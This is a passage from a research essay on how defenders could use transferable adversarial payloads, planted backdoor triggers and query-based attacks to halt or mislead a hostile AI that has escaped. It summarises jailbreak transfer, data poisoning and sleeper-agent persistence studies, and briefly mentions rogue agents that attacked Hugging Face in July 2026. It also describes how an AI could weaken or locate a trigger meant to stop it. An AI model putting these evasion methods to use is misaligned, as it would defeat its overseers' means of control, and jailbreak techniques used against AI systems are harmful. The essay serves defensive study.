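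On average, fine-tuning cut GCG's success rate from 48% to 22%. Probe-Guided Projection's rate fell less, from about 95% to 76%. In most cases, payloads from the model the target was fine-tuned from worked better than payloads from an unrelated model.

Fine-tuning had not made the models harder to attack in general. When Tan and colleagues ran GCG directly on the fine-tuned models, it succeeded 50% of the time on average, about as often as it had on the originals. Fine-tuning had changed which payloads worked, and many of the old ones failed. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) found that fine-tuning often makes models more vulnerable, though larger models are less affected. If the developer obtained the altered weights, it could rerun the search on them.

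The 76% figure is probably too high for a real case. The fine-tuning was light, with one pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples. The researchers also fine-tuned the practice copies and the targets with the same settings, whereas a developer would have to guess how a stolen model had been changed. Changing the learning rate or the number of passes had little effect, though, and further training with human feedback lowered success by only 5 to 13 points. Payloads worked 52% to 64% of the time on two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, but for those models the researchers trained only a small set of added weights.

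Query access would help too. When the researchers could also send queries to fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, their attack success rate rose from 66–78% to 75–85%, depending on the dataset.

An attack that forces a preset answer is harder to transfer. Wang and colleagues tested payloads on six models that others had fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B. A payload designed only on the original succeeded between 0% and 30% of the time, averaging 9%. Designing it on the best combination of versions and templates raised the average to 34%. Success also depended on the type of training. The simpler payload worked 34% of the time on a model trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses people's choices between pairs of answers. On two models trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, it worked at least as often as on the original.

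### Removed refusals and heavy retraining

People who steal a model may strip its refusals so that it will help with crimes, and an AI could do the same to its own copies. The jailbreak results don't carry over well to a stripped model, because the fine-tuned models that Tan and colleagues tested still refused nearly all the harmful requests when there was no payload. A jailbreak works by getting past those refusals, which a stripped model lacks. They also suspect that their payloads transfer because they push the model's hidden states out of regions linked to safety training, and stripping might alter those regions.

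Payloads with some other purpose might do better. If the stripping involves only light fine-tuning, the preset-answer experiments are a closer comparison, and they suggest that a payload designed using only the original would usually fail. The developer could strip refusals from its own copy by several known methods and design the payload using the resulting copies. This should help for the same reason practice copies helped in the other experiments, although it hasn't been tested on a stripped target.

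An attack designed on a retained copy is least likely to work if the target has since been heavily retrained. The six models in Wang and colleagues' test included two that had been, CodeLlama for programming and Llemma for mathematics. The payload designed on the original produced the preset answer 0% of the time on CodeLlama and 2% on Llemma, and even the best combination reached only 12% and 4%. On a Chinese-language version of Llama 2, the best combination reached 60%, compared with 8% for the simpler payload.

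Deliberate changes to a model's weights could make attacks developed on the retained copy fail sooner. Tan and colleagues found that secretly rearranging a model's weights before fine-tuning, without changing its behaviour, cut the success rate of their attacks to between 16% and 34%.

### Triggers planted before the escape

A developer could also prepare in advance by planting a response to a secret phrase in the model, as Aaronson imagines. Security researchers call this a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. They usually study backdoors as a threat, in which an outsider poisons the training data with documents that teach the behaviour. A developer could use the same technique on its own model, and would then not need to search for a payload after an escape.

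Poisoning a model takes very few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

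Making a hostile AI write gibberish would be useful, because it couldn't then issue working commands. In other experiments, Souly and colleagues used triggers to make a model switch from English to German, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Similar phrases rarely set off these behaviours, and the fine-tuned model did about as well on standard tests as one without a trigger. A developer could therefore plant a trigger without making its product noticeably worse. All these models are small by current standards, so it is less certain that a few hundred documents would be enough for a leading model.

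#### Whether a trigger survives

Safety training does not reliably remove triggers. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), summarised in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave badly only when a trigger appeared, then tried to train the behaviour away. It could persist through fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

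These results worried safety researchers, but they are encouraging for a developer that wants its own trigger to last. Souly and colleagues add that the triggers persisted more in larger models, and that Hubinger's team did not plant them during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Souly's team did not test whether their own triggers survived safety training. They did find that more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching trigger, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned documents into the data.

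Fingerprints that developers train into their models provide more recent evidence, because many of them are triggers that produce a harmless reply. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints survived quantisation and that most survived fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. The method in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* still worked after half the model's weights were removed.

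Fingerprints hold up less well against a thief who is trying to defeat them. The attacks in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* stopped owners from verifying most existing kinds of fingerprint almost every time, with little loss in the model's usefulness. A planted trigger is therefore likely to survive thieves who only want to adapt the model for their own purposes, but much less likely to survive an AI that expects a trigger and tries to defeat it.

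#### Whether the AI or a thief could turn it to their advantage

An AI with its own weights can study them indefinitely, and it may know from published research that developers plant triggers. Even without finding the trigger phrase, it could train itself on clean text to weaken any trigger, or use Aaronson's countermeasure of wrapping itself in code that intercepts suspicious outputs. But it would struggle to check whether the training had worked without knowing the phrase. The "Sleeper Agents" result suggests that a model can seem clean after such training and still respond to its trigger.

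The AI might also find the trigger phrase in the developer's files. It could search the training data for odd documents if it had administrator rights like those of the July 2026 agents. The developer could reduce this risk by planting the phrase in a separate training run and keeping the records offline.

A stolen phrase would be a more serious problem for everyone else. Every customer's copy of the model would have the same trigger, so anyone who learned the phrase could disable those copies by putting it on a web page or in an email that the copies read. This is a strong reason not to plant a trigger in a model that runs software for hospitals or power companies. The developer could limit the damage from a leak by giving its internal research models a different trigger from the commercial version. Outsiders may also have planted triggers already, since 250 documents on the public web might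 be enough. A developer that found such documents in its training data would gain a trigger it had not planned.

Unlike payloads that people design afterwards, a trigger can be used without access to the weights. The developer could give the trigger phrase to the police or to a company under attack, and a victim who didn't know which model it faced could try phrases from several developers. But each use would risk exposing the phrase, because the AI's other copies, or the people running them, could read the text that stopped the first copy and block it. The developer would therefore want to reach as many copies as possible at the same time.

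## Building a proxy model and transferring the attack

Human attackers who don't have the hostile AI's weights may have to design their payload on a proxy model, for instance if the target's developer refuses to help or if nobody knows which model the target is. The proxy could be an open-weight model or one the attackers train themselves on data similar to the target's training data.

The payloads in the previous section transferred from a model to versions fine-tuned from its weights. Separately trained models start from different random weights and often differ in design and data. Payloads still transfer between some of them, apparently because the models have learned to rely on the same patterns.

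### Features that models share

A classifier learns to use any pattern in its training data that helps it predict the label. People use some of these patterns too, such as a cat's ears or tail, but others are faint regularities in the pixels that people cannot see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial attacks work by altering these faint patterns. The patterns are in the data, so separately trained models tend to learn the same ones, and an attack on one model often affects the others.

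"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines useful and robust features for a problem with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature f turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning that f(x) tends to have the same sign as y. It is robust if this average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each image. Some features are useful but not robust. They predict well on ordinary images, but a tiny change can reverse their sign. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize a model for using them.

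To find out how much these fragile features contribute, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they might slightly alter the pixels in a picture of a dog until a trained classifier called it a cat, then label it "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. When they chose the false labels at random, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original pictures. On a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%.

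Some of the accuracy might come from traces of the new class's visible features in the altered pictures. Gabriel Goh examined this and found that such leakage could explain a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment avoids the problem by giving every picture of one class the same false label. If all the dogs are labelled "cat", a classifier that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats and fail the test. The new classifier was still right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet subset, so it must have learned mostly from patterns that people cannot see.

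Ilyas and colleagues then connected these patterns to transfer. They altered pictures using one type of network, ResNet-50, and trained five types of network on the results. The types that learned most from the altered pictures were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial images fooled most often. The theory predicts this result, though five types is a small sample. Preetum Nakkiran checked this link from the other direction by constructing adversarial images that do not transfer, and classifiers could not learn anything useful from them.

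Some payloads exploit a pattern in the data and others a quirk of one network. Both kinds work equally well on the proxy, so attackers who test a payload only there can't tell which kind they have found.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features are entangled with robust ones, so even a change that looks like noise can be related to something a person would recognise. The paper uses this relationship to build attacks that transfer well even when they aim for one particular wrong answer. Such targeted attacks are harder than causing just any error, but humans would need them to make a hostile AI mistake a decoy for a real server.

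### How much a proxy's gradient helps

If two models rely on the same pattern, altering it raises the loss of both, so their gradients point partly in the same direction. According to *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025), Demontis and colleagues proposed in 2019 that gradient similarity and model complexity both influence transfer.

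A short calculation shows why the angle between the gradients matters. Let L be the target's loss, ∇L its gradient at the input x, and δ a change to the input whose total length is at most ε. For a small change,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L · δ

Attackers with the target's weights would point δ along ∇L, and the loss would rise by about ε‖∇L‖, where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient. Attackers with only a proxy have to point δ along the proxy's gradient instead. If θ is the angle between the two gradients, then

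rise in the target's loss ≈ ε‖∇L_target‖ cos θ

Suppose that cos θ is 0.2. The gradients are then about 78 degrees apart, nearly a right angle, but the attack still has a fifth of the white-box effect. In a picture with a million adjustable values, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. The proxy's direction is therefore around 200 times as effective as a random one.

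In a simpler version of the same example, the attack changes every pixel by an equal amount and uses the gradient only to decide whether to make it lighter or darker. If all pixels matter equally and the proxy gives the right direction for 60% of them, those pixels raise the target's loss and the other 40% lower it, so the attack keeps 20% of the white-box effect. A proxy therefore only has to be right about slightly more than half the pixels to be useful.

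An attack with a fifth of the effect won't necessarily succeed a fifth as often, because a classifier changes its answer only when the loss has risen far enough. A weak attack may fail on nearly every image, or succeed on many if their labels were already close to changing. Attackers can compensate with a larger change, but with a cosine of 0.2 it would need to be about five times as large, which might be noticeable. The estimate is also less reliable over a long search, because the attack may move into a region where the proxy fails for reasons specific to it. For text, attackers can use the estimate only to choose which token swaps to try, as in GCG.

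Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, compared gradient alignment with actual transfer. Their proxy was a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. They designed pixel changes in three ways, starting from a real photograph, from random noise, and from the average of the images in a dataset. They then added each change to a real photograph, and all three methods defeated the proxy.

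The changes designed on noise or on the average image lost more of their effect on ALBEF and TCL, two models that combine pictures and text differently from CLIP. They kept more of it on another version of CLIP. The cosines showed a similar pattern, as directions found on real photographs agreed better with the gradients of ALBEF and TCL. When the picture contains little to attack, the search seems to rely more on features specific to the proxy and closely related models.

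Yu and colleagues use this to improve the attack. At each step, they compute one gradient for the real attack and another for a change designed on an image with almost no content. They treat the second gradient as an estimate of what is specific to the proxy, and subtract from the first the part that points in the same direction. This requires no access to the target, so human attackers could apply it to any proxy.

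### Choosing a proxy

#### Training data

If models share weaknesses because they learn from similar data, attackers should look for a proxy trained on the same data as the target. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, came close to testing the effect of data alone. A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. It usually combines an already trained vision network and language model with a small connector that passes information from one to the other.

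The researchers used four such models that had started from identical parts, including the same random connector. One had trained on a single dataset, and the other three on that dataset plus one or two more. They designed an image to make the first model give harmful answers, and had the language model Claude 3 Opus rate the answers for harmfulness. The score reached about 87.5% on the first model. On the other three, it rose from about 15% without the attack to between 40% and 60%. The attack therefore transferred only partially, even though the models shared their starting point and much of their data.

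But more data also meant more training, and a second test suggests that the amount of training matters too. The researchers designed an image on a model that had passed through its data once, then tried it on later versions that differed only in having trained longer on the same data. After three passes, the score had fallen to about 40%, close to the roughly 30% that the model scored without an attack, so the extra training had removed most of the effect. People who want to imitate a hostile AI's training would need to know which data its developer trained it on and for how long.

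#### Architecture and shared parts

A small model can be a good proxy for a larger one of the same design. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) found that attacks transferred strongly from DenseNet121 to DenseNet201, from EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7, and from the smallest vision transformer used as a proxy to a larger one. In each pair, the two networks process images in similar ways. This would help people facing a hostile AI if its developer had also released a small open-weight model with a similar design, though they would first have to identify the developer.

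An attack can transfer between models with different architectures. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the version of CLIP that remained vulnerable used a different type of image network from the proxy. Related models tend to have the same developer, training method and data, so it is often hard to tell which similarity makes an attack transfer.

Attacks can also fail to transfer between models that share parts. Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer between many vision-language models that shared a vision network or a language model. In one test, two models started from identical parts. The first model's connector and language model were trained together from the beginning, while the second model's connector was trained alone before both were trained together. An image that jailbroke the first model had no effect on the second. The researchers infer that transfer depends heavily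 on how visual information enters the language model. A hostile AI might use a vision network that anyone can download, but a payload designed on that network would still have to affect the parts of the AI that process the network's output.

#### Several proxies at once

Using several proxies can cancel out their individual quirks. Suppose that each of n proxies has a gradient with cosine c to the target's gradient and cosine r to every other proxy's. If the gradients are equally long, their average has this cosine with the target's gradient:

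c × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r))

If c is 0.2 and the proxies share only what they have in common with the target, r is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Three proxies then raise the cosine from 0.2 to 0.33, and ten raise it to 0.54. But if the proxies also share features that the target lacks, so that r is 0.5, three proxies raise the cosine only to 0.24, and no number of proxies can raise it above 0.28. Attackers should therefore choose proxies that differ from one another, unless they can find several that closely resemble the target.

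Schaeffer and colleagues found that an attack transferred very well when the proxies closely resembled the target. They took nine versions of one vision-language model that differed in a single detail of training, and attacked each version with an image designed on the other eight. Against most targets, the image worked almost as well as possible, and far better than an image designed on one or two versions. It still failed against the version whose connector was trained separately. By contrast, images designed on eight ordinary vision-language models jailbroke all eight but no models outside that group.

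Attackers can also hold a model back in this way to test a payload before they use it. They can design it on all their proxies except one, then try it on the last one. If it fails there, they have little reason to expect it to work on a hostile AI, which may differ even more from the models they designed it on.

#### Robustly trained proxies

Awad and colleagues found that a model with adversarial training is a good proxy for designing attacks on other models, even though it is harder to attack itself. They adversarially trained 36 image-classifier architectures and compared them with ordinary versions. In the main test, they designed attacks on four small architectures and tried them on eight larger ones, using 2,000 photographs and changing each pixel by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the average share of altered images that the targets still labelled correctly, so a lower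 figure means a more successful attack.

| Proxy's training | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinarily trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 13% | 27% |
| Ordinary | 48% | 33% |

Adversarially trained proxies produced more effective attacks on both types of target, and their advantage was largest against targets that had also been adversarially trained. Attacks from ordinary proxies did limited damage to those targets, because the targets labelled only 50% to 72% of unaltered images correctly.

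Awad and colleagues looked for the reason by measuring which pixels influenced each model's answer. For a photograph of an ostrich, the ordinary model relied heavily on feather texture and patches of background, whereas the adversarially trained one relied on the head, body and legs. An attack designed on the adversarially trained model has to disturb features that many other models also use. This is consistent with *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, which describes visible features and seemingly meaningless changes as entangled.

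The adversarially trained targets had learned to resist changes of only 2 per pixel, and the test used 16, so we can't infer from the result how well a robust proxy would do against a target that could withstand changes that large. But the result suggests that training a hostile AI to resist attacks would not fully protect it from payloads designed on other hardened models, and that human attackers should include hardened models among their proxies if they can.

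### Images that change what a model sees

Attacks that make a model describe the wrong scene now transfer to commercial systems most of the time. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested one such attack on 24 multimodal models, which accept both pictures and text. The attacker slightly alters a source picture, such as a photograph of a dog, to make a model describe a target picture instead, such as a photograph of a market. They sent no queries to the models they were attacking while designing the images.

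Nie and colleagues used three versions of CLIP as proxies. CLIP turns each picture or caption into a vector and places a picture close to captions that fit it. The attack moves the altered picture's vector towards those of the target picture and its caption, and away from that of the original picture's caption. Other attacks had done this using only the proxy's last layer. Nie and colleagues found that pictures and captions were already well aligned in several earlier layers, and that some of these resembled layers in other companies' models more closely than the last layer did. They therefore made the altered picture match the target picture and caption in a range of late layers.

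Their attack also tries to avoid changes that work on only one proxy. It switches off random parts of the proxies at each step, and crops the pictures in different ways. It then looks for a change with a high value of

μ − λσ²

where μ is the average match across proxies and crops, σ² is the variance of those matches, and λ sets how heavily the attack penalises variation. Three matches of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 have the same average as three matches of 0.5, but the attack prefers the second set. A change that works moderately on all the proxies is more likely to rely on something that the target shares.

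With pixel changes of up to 16 out of 255, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models. The rate was 77.2% on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Google's Gemini 3.1. The lowest rate among the ten was 62.3%, on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5. On Seed 2.0, which was not one of the ten, the attack succeeded 49.2% of the time. M-Attack, a method from 2025, averaged 36.2% on the same ten models using the same three proxies, and two other methods from that year succeeded about 2% of the time or less. Earlier failures to transfer were therefore partly due to the attacks, not just to differences between the models.

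The test for success was fairly loose. A language model compared the target model's descriptions of the altered picture and the real target picture, and the attack counted as a success if the similarity score was above 0.5. A description could pass with many details wrong. Getting a hostile AI to read a particular address or command from a picture would require much more precision.

The attack succeeded more often with more proxies and with a larger permitted pixel change, as the gradient calculation would suggest. On six of the commercial models, the average success rate was between 60.0% and 74.9% with one or two proxies and 81.4% with three. A fourth proxy, another version of CLIP, added less than a percentage point. When the researchers halved the permitted pixel change from 16 to 8, the rate fell from 81.4% to 47.7%.

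The altered pictures also affected tasks other than description. When Nie and colleagues asked six models questions about the source pictures, average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. In another test, models had to say whether a picture contained violence or other unsafe material. The attack cut the share of unsafe pictures recognised from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The models justified their wrong verdicts by describing harmless scenes, so changing how they interpreted the pictures had also changed their decisions.

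#### Whether reasoning helps the target

Nie and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helps a model notice that something is wrong. They ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the attack's success rate. On GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with high effort. In one case, the model resisted an image when it answered directly but described the target scene after reasoning.

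The six-point rise may be partly chance, and the researchers don't claim that reasoning always makes matters worse. But reasoning would plausibly do little to help, because the model reasons from a representation of the picture that the attack has already altered. The models in these tests had no independent evidence to compare with the picture, such as a second camera or the text behind a web page. A hostile AI with such evidence would have a better chance of resisting the attack.

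The results matter to human attackers mostly if the hostile AI relies on images, such as screenshots of a computer it operates or camera images from a robot it controls. They would matter much less against agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which worked largely by running commands and reading the output.

### Images that change what a model does

Schaeffer and colleagues wanted a single image that would make a vision-language model give useful answers to many kinds of harmful request, which is more ambitious than changing a description. They worked with more than 40 open models, which differed in their vision networks, language models, training data and safety training.

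With access to the weights, the researchers designed images to attack 30 of the models individually. They always succeeded, usually within 500 steps of the search, but none of these images had much effect on any other model. An image designed to attack eight models at once also failed on models outside that group, although the search took no longer than it did for one model.

They suggest that an image may offer too many possibilities. The number of possible 20-token text payloads is about a hundred digits long, while the number of possible images at the size they used is nearly two million digits long. A search can therefore find an image that jailbreaks eight models at once by exploiting separate quirks in each, rather than a weakness the models share. If this is right, adding more unrelated proxies would help little, and attackers would do better to restrict the search to changes that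 are likely to transfer.

Others had similar trouble. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Qi and colleagues' images made the answers of models they weren't designed on more toxic without fully jailbreaking them, and that Bailey and colleagues could not get images designed on two models to transfer. A later paper claimed successful transfer, but Schaeffer and colleagues consider its conditions different from their own. They do not conclude that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks.

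Two years later, Nie and colleagues showed how much a better method can improve transfer, so the failures from 2024 should now count for less. Their result does not overturn those failures, though, because making a model describe a market is a different task from making it obey.

### Text payloads

Text jailbreaks have transferred to systems whose weights the attackers did not have. Zou and colleagues, who introduced GCG, designed strings on open models that also worked on the 2023 commercial chatbots GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) questioned how general such strings are.

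Ball and colleagues tried to find out when these strings transfer. They used GCG on four fairly small open models, Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B. On each model, they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 in total. They then tried the suffixes on other requests and other models.

Their explanation uses a refusal direction, an idea from earlier work by Arditi and colleagues. When a language model reads a request, its internal activity at a given layer forms a vector. The refusal direction is the average vector for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones:

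v = average(a_harmful) − average(a_harmless)

Subtracting v from the model's activity makes it refuse less, and adding v makes it refuse even harmless requests. Let a be the vector for a request on its own and a′ the vector for the same request with a suffix. The suffix's push, a · v − a′ · v, measures how far the suffix moves the model away from refusing. For example, if a · v is 5 and a′ · v is 1, the push is 4.

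Suffixes with a strong push were more likely to transfer, and requests that produced weak refusal activity in the first place were easier targets. Movement in other directions mattered less, and its effect depended on the model. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a poor predictor of whether a suffix for one would work on the other, accounting for less than 5% of the variation in success on every model.

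Suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak. This resembles what Awad and colleagues found with robust image classifiers, but the comparison covers only two small models, and Qwen may have been the easier target regardless of the proxy.

Like other jailbreaks, these suffixes would probably do little to an alignment-stripped model. They may not be much use against other hostile AIs either, since human attackers seldom want the target to refuse less. If the target has kept its refusals, a suffix that moves it along v and makes it decline its next task might be more useful. This is speculative, because all of Ball and colleagues' suffixes aimed at getting compliance.

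#### Changing how a model represents text

Other text attacks change how a model represents text rather than how it behaves. In *Vulnerable Code Search*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked code search tools, which turn queries and code into vectors and return the code whose vector is closest to the query's. The attack renames functions and variables in an irrelevant piece of code to move its vector closer to that of a chosen query, without changing how the code runs.

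The method uses the same kind of first-order estimate as the earlier gradient calculation. For each token in a name, it estimates how much each possible replacement would raise the similarity to the query and picks the one with the largest estimated gain. The replacements must also follow the original naming style so that the code does not look obviously odd.

On the two proxies, the attack raised the similarity for more than 97% of 20,000 pairs of queries and code. It also raised similarity in a search model about 60 times larger than one of the proxies, and in Voyage-code-3, whose weights are not public. In one example, similarity rose from 0.26 to 0.68 on the small proxy and from 0.02 to 0.47 on the larger model. The attack also worked on general language models used for retrieval, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. On one benchmark, a standard measure of how high the right result appears in the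 list fell by as much as 77%.

Wang, Huang and colleagues also found that the size of the increase on the small model predicted the increase on larger ones well. Attackers could therefore rank their payloads on a small proxy and use the best of them. This was not possible with the image jailbreaks, because success on the proxy barely predicted success on the target.

The method succeeds partly because it favors new names that resemble words in the query, and any search tool that matches words would respond to them. A person might also be misled by a function called "load_fast" that does something else. But human attackers could use this weakness even if people can see it. If a hostile AI uses a search tool to find code or documents, attackers could target the tool to make a decoy rank high in its results, without knowing which model the AI runs on. The AI might still notice that the decoy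 was irrelevant when reading it.

### Does perception transfer more readily than behaviour?

The image results suggest that attacks on what a model perceives transfer better than attacks on how it behaves. An attack designed on three CLIP models changed what commercial systems saw about three-quarters of the time, while images designed on eight vision-language models failed to jailbreak any model outside the group. A plausible explanation is that models trained on pictures of the same world must represent many of the same things, such as dogs and markets, to perform well. How they turn those representations into actions can vary much more, because it depends on each developer's instructions, examples and safety training. An attack on perception only needs to affect the representations that models share, because the target will then respond to what it wrongly perceives as it normally would.

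But besides having different aims, the two studies used different proxies, targets and search methods, and the more successful one benefited from two years of further research. Perception attacks from as recently as 2025 sometimes failed almost completely. The test for the perception attack was also easier, since a roughly similar description counted as success, whereas a jailbreak image had to produce useful answers to a wide range of harmful requests. A fair comparison would keep the models, the permitted pixel changes and the search method the same, and vary only the aim.

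The text results are more mixed. Changes to code transferred well from small search models to much larger ones, as the explanation would predict. But some jailbreak suffixes also transfer, even though they change behaviour. They may be an exception because many developers train their models to refuse similar requests, which gives those models a similar internal signal for an attack to suppress. On this view, an attack on a behaviour transfers when separate developers have trained that behaviour into their models in much the same way. Few developers have trained their models to shut down when they read a particular piece of text, so models probably share no weakness of that kind for a proxy to reveal.

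People who have only a proxy would do better to look for a payload that makes the hostile AI misjudge its surroundings than one that makes it obey. For example, they could try to make a worthless file look valuable so that the AI wastes time on it. This could delay or mislead the AI, but only while it trusted what it saw.

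## Attacking through queries and observed behaviour

People who design a payload on a proxy find out whether it works only when they try it on the target. If they can try many times, they can use each response to improve the next attempt. Published attacks do this by estimating a gradient from returned scores, searching for the point where a decision changes, or training a proxy on the target's answers. All of these methods need many responses, and a hostile AI may give very few.

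### Estimating a gradient from scores

Attackers who can see a score but not the weights can change the input slightly and measure what happens to the loss. They choose a random direction u of length 1 and a small step h, then query the target at a point on either side of the input x:

slope along u ≈ (L(x + hu) − L(x − hu)) / 2h

If h is 0.01 and the two losses are 2.03 and 2.01, the slope is 1, so the attackers move the input along u to raise the loss. If the slope were negative, they would move it the other way. After each move, they pick a new direction and repeat.

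Each pair of queries measures the slope in only one direction, so the method needs many queries. With m random directions and d adjustable values, the estimate has a cosine of about √(m/d) with the true gradient, as long as m is much smaller than d. The proxy in the earlier worked example had a cosine of 0.2. For a picture with a million adjustable values, matching that cosine would take 40,000 directions, or 80,000 queries, for a single step of the attack.

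Attackers can save queries by changing whole blocks of pixels together. With 1,000 blocks, 80 queries are enough to estimate a change that has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the best block-by-block change, though even the best one is weaker than a change that adjusts every pixel separately. Attackers can also take many inaccurate steps instead of a few good ones. Guan, Jin and Wang (2026) used this second approach on three open vision-language models in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*. They allowed 50,000 model evaluations, and the search took 10 to 30 hours. With no limit on the pixel changes, their images jailbroke the models on 60% to 83% of the test requests.

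The attack relies on knowing the probability the model gives to particular answers. Guan and colleagues could read these probabilities because they ran the models themselves, but someone watching a hostile AI from outside would not see them.

### Searching with decisions only

If attackers see only the target's decisions, they can look for the boundary between two decisions. They start with an input that produces the response they want and move it towards an ordinary-looking input until the response changes. If each query halves the remaining distance, ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance. The attackers then try small sideways steps near the boundary. The share of these steps that still produce the response they want shows which way the boundary slopes, so they can follow it towards an input that looks more ordinary.

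An attack that uses only yes-or-no answers usually takes more queries than one that uses scores, because each answer carries at most one bit of information. People could get such answers from a hostile AI by observing, for example, whether it opened a file or contacted a server. But the search has to start with a payload that works, so people without one would first have to find one some other way. The search then makes the payload less obvious, which would help if the AI's harness filtered out strange inputs.

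### Training a proxy on the target's answers

Attackers can also send the target a set of inputs, record the answers, and train their own model to reproduce them, which researchers call model extraction. They can make up the inputs, take them from an existing dataset, or choose each new batch according to where the imitation still disagrees with the target. Because they have the imitation's weights, they can then use white-box methods on it.

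Copying a narrow behaviour can be cheap. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (2025), Yao, Xia and colleagues trained a small open model to imitate the safety filters of three commercial chatbots, and matched the filters' rules more than 92% of the time for under $85 in query fees. A filter only has to judge whether text is acceptable, so this price is weak evidence of what it would cost to imitate an agent that makes plans and writes programs.

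### How long the queries would take

Suppose an attack needs 10,000 queries, and the attackers have one usable encounter with the hostile AI every hour. The attack would take about 417 days. The 50,000 evaluations that Guan and colleagues allowed would take almost six years at that rate. The AI could retrain itself many times during the attack, and the early answers would then have come from a model that no longer existed.

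One encounter an hour may be too low an estimate for an AI that is breaking into someone's computers. During the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face recorded an average of roughly 160 actions an hour. If the company had been able to put a chosen input into the result of every action, it could have made 10,000 queries in about two and a half days. More copies of the AI would also give defenders more useful encounters, provided the copies respond alike.

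Attackers would need more encounters because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same payload may work once and fail the next time. If one payload works 10% of the time and another works 20% of the time, attackers would need to try each about 200 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At one encounter an hour, this comparison would take about 17 days.

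### What counts as a query to an agent

A chatbot answers each message, so queries to it are easy to count. An agent that roams the internet decides what to open. Attackers can use an encounter with it as a query only if the agent reads their input, they see a reaction, and they can tell which input caused it.

An attack with no visible effect is hard to interpret. Suppose attackers leave a payload in 100 places, the AI has a 10% chance of reading each one, and the payload works on 10% of readings. Each copy then has a 1% chance of success, and the chance that none works is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If nothing happens, the attackers can't tell whether they need a better payload or a better place to put it.

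A fake service that logs its visitors would help attackers tell whether the agent received their text but didn't follow it, or never received it. But the log shows only that the agent's harness fetched the text. The harness may have shortened or filtered it before the model read anything.

Late reactions also slow the search. If each result takes a day to appear, attackers who wait for it can improve their payload only once a day. They can test many variants at the same time, but then they can't use the result of one test to design the next. The agent's context also changes between encounters, so a payload that would have worked an hour earlier may fail because the agent is now working on another task.

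An agent that reads a false file and changes its plans might show no sign of it on any machine its opponents can watch. Attackers may therefore struggle to tell whether a payload meant to mislead the AI has worked, and such payloads seemed the most promising kind to design on a proxy. A payload meant to halt the AI is easier to check because the AI's activity stops if it works, though the activity could also stop for an unrelated reason.

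### Detecting repeated probing

To measure a slope, attackers have to send almost identical inputs, which ordinary users seldom do. A stateful defence remembers recent inputs and flags a source whose new inputs are too similar to its earlier ones, so the operator can refuse to answer. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such a defence could also update the target while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

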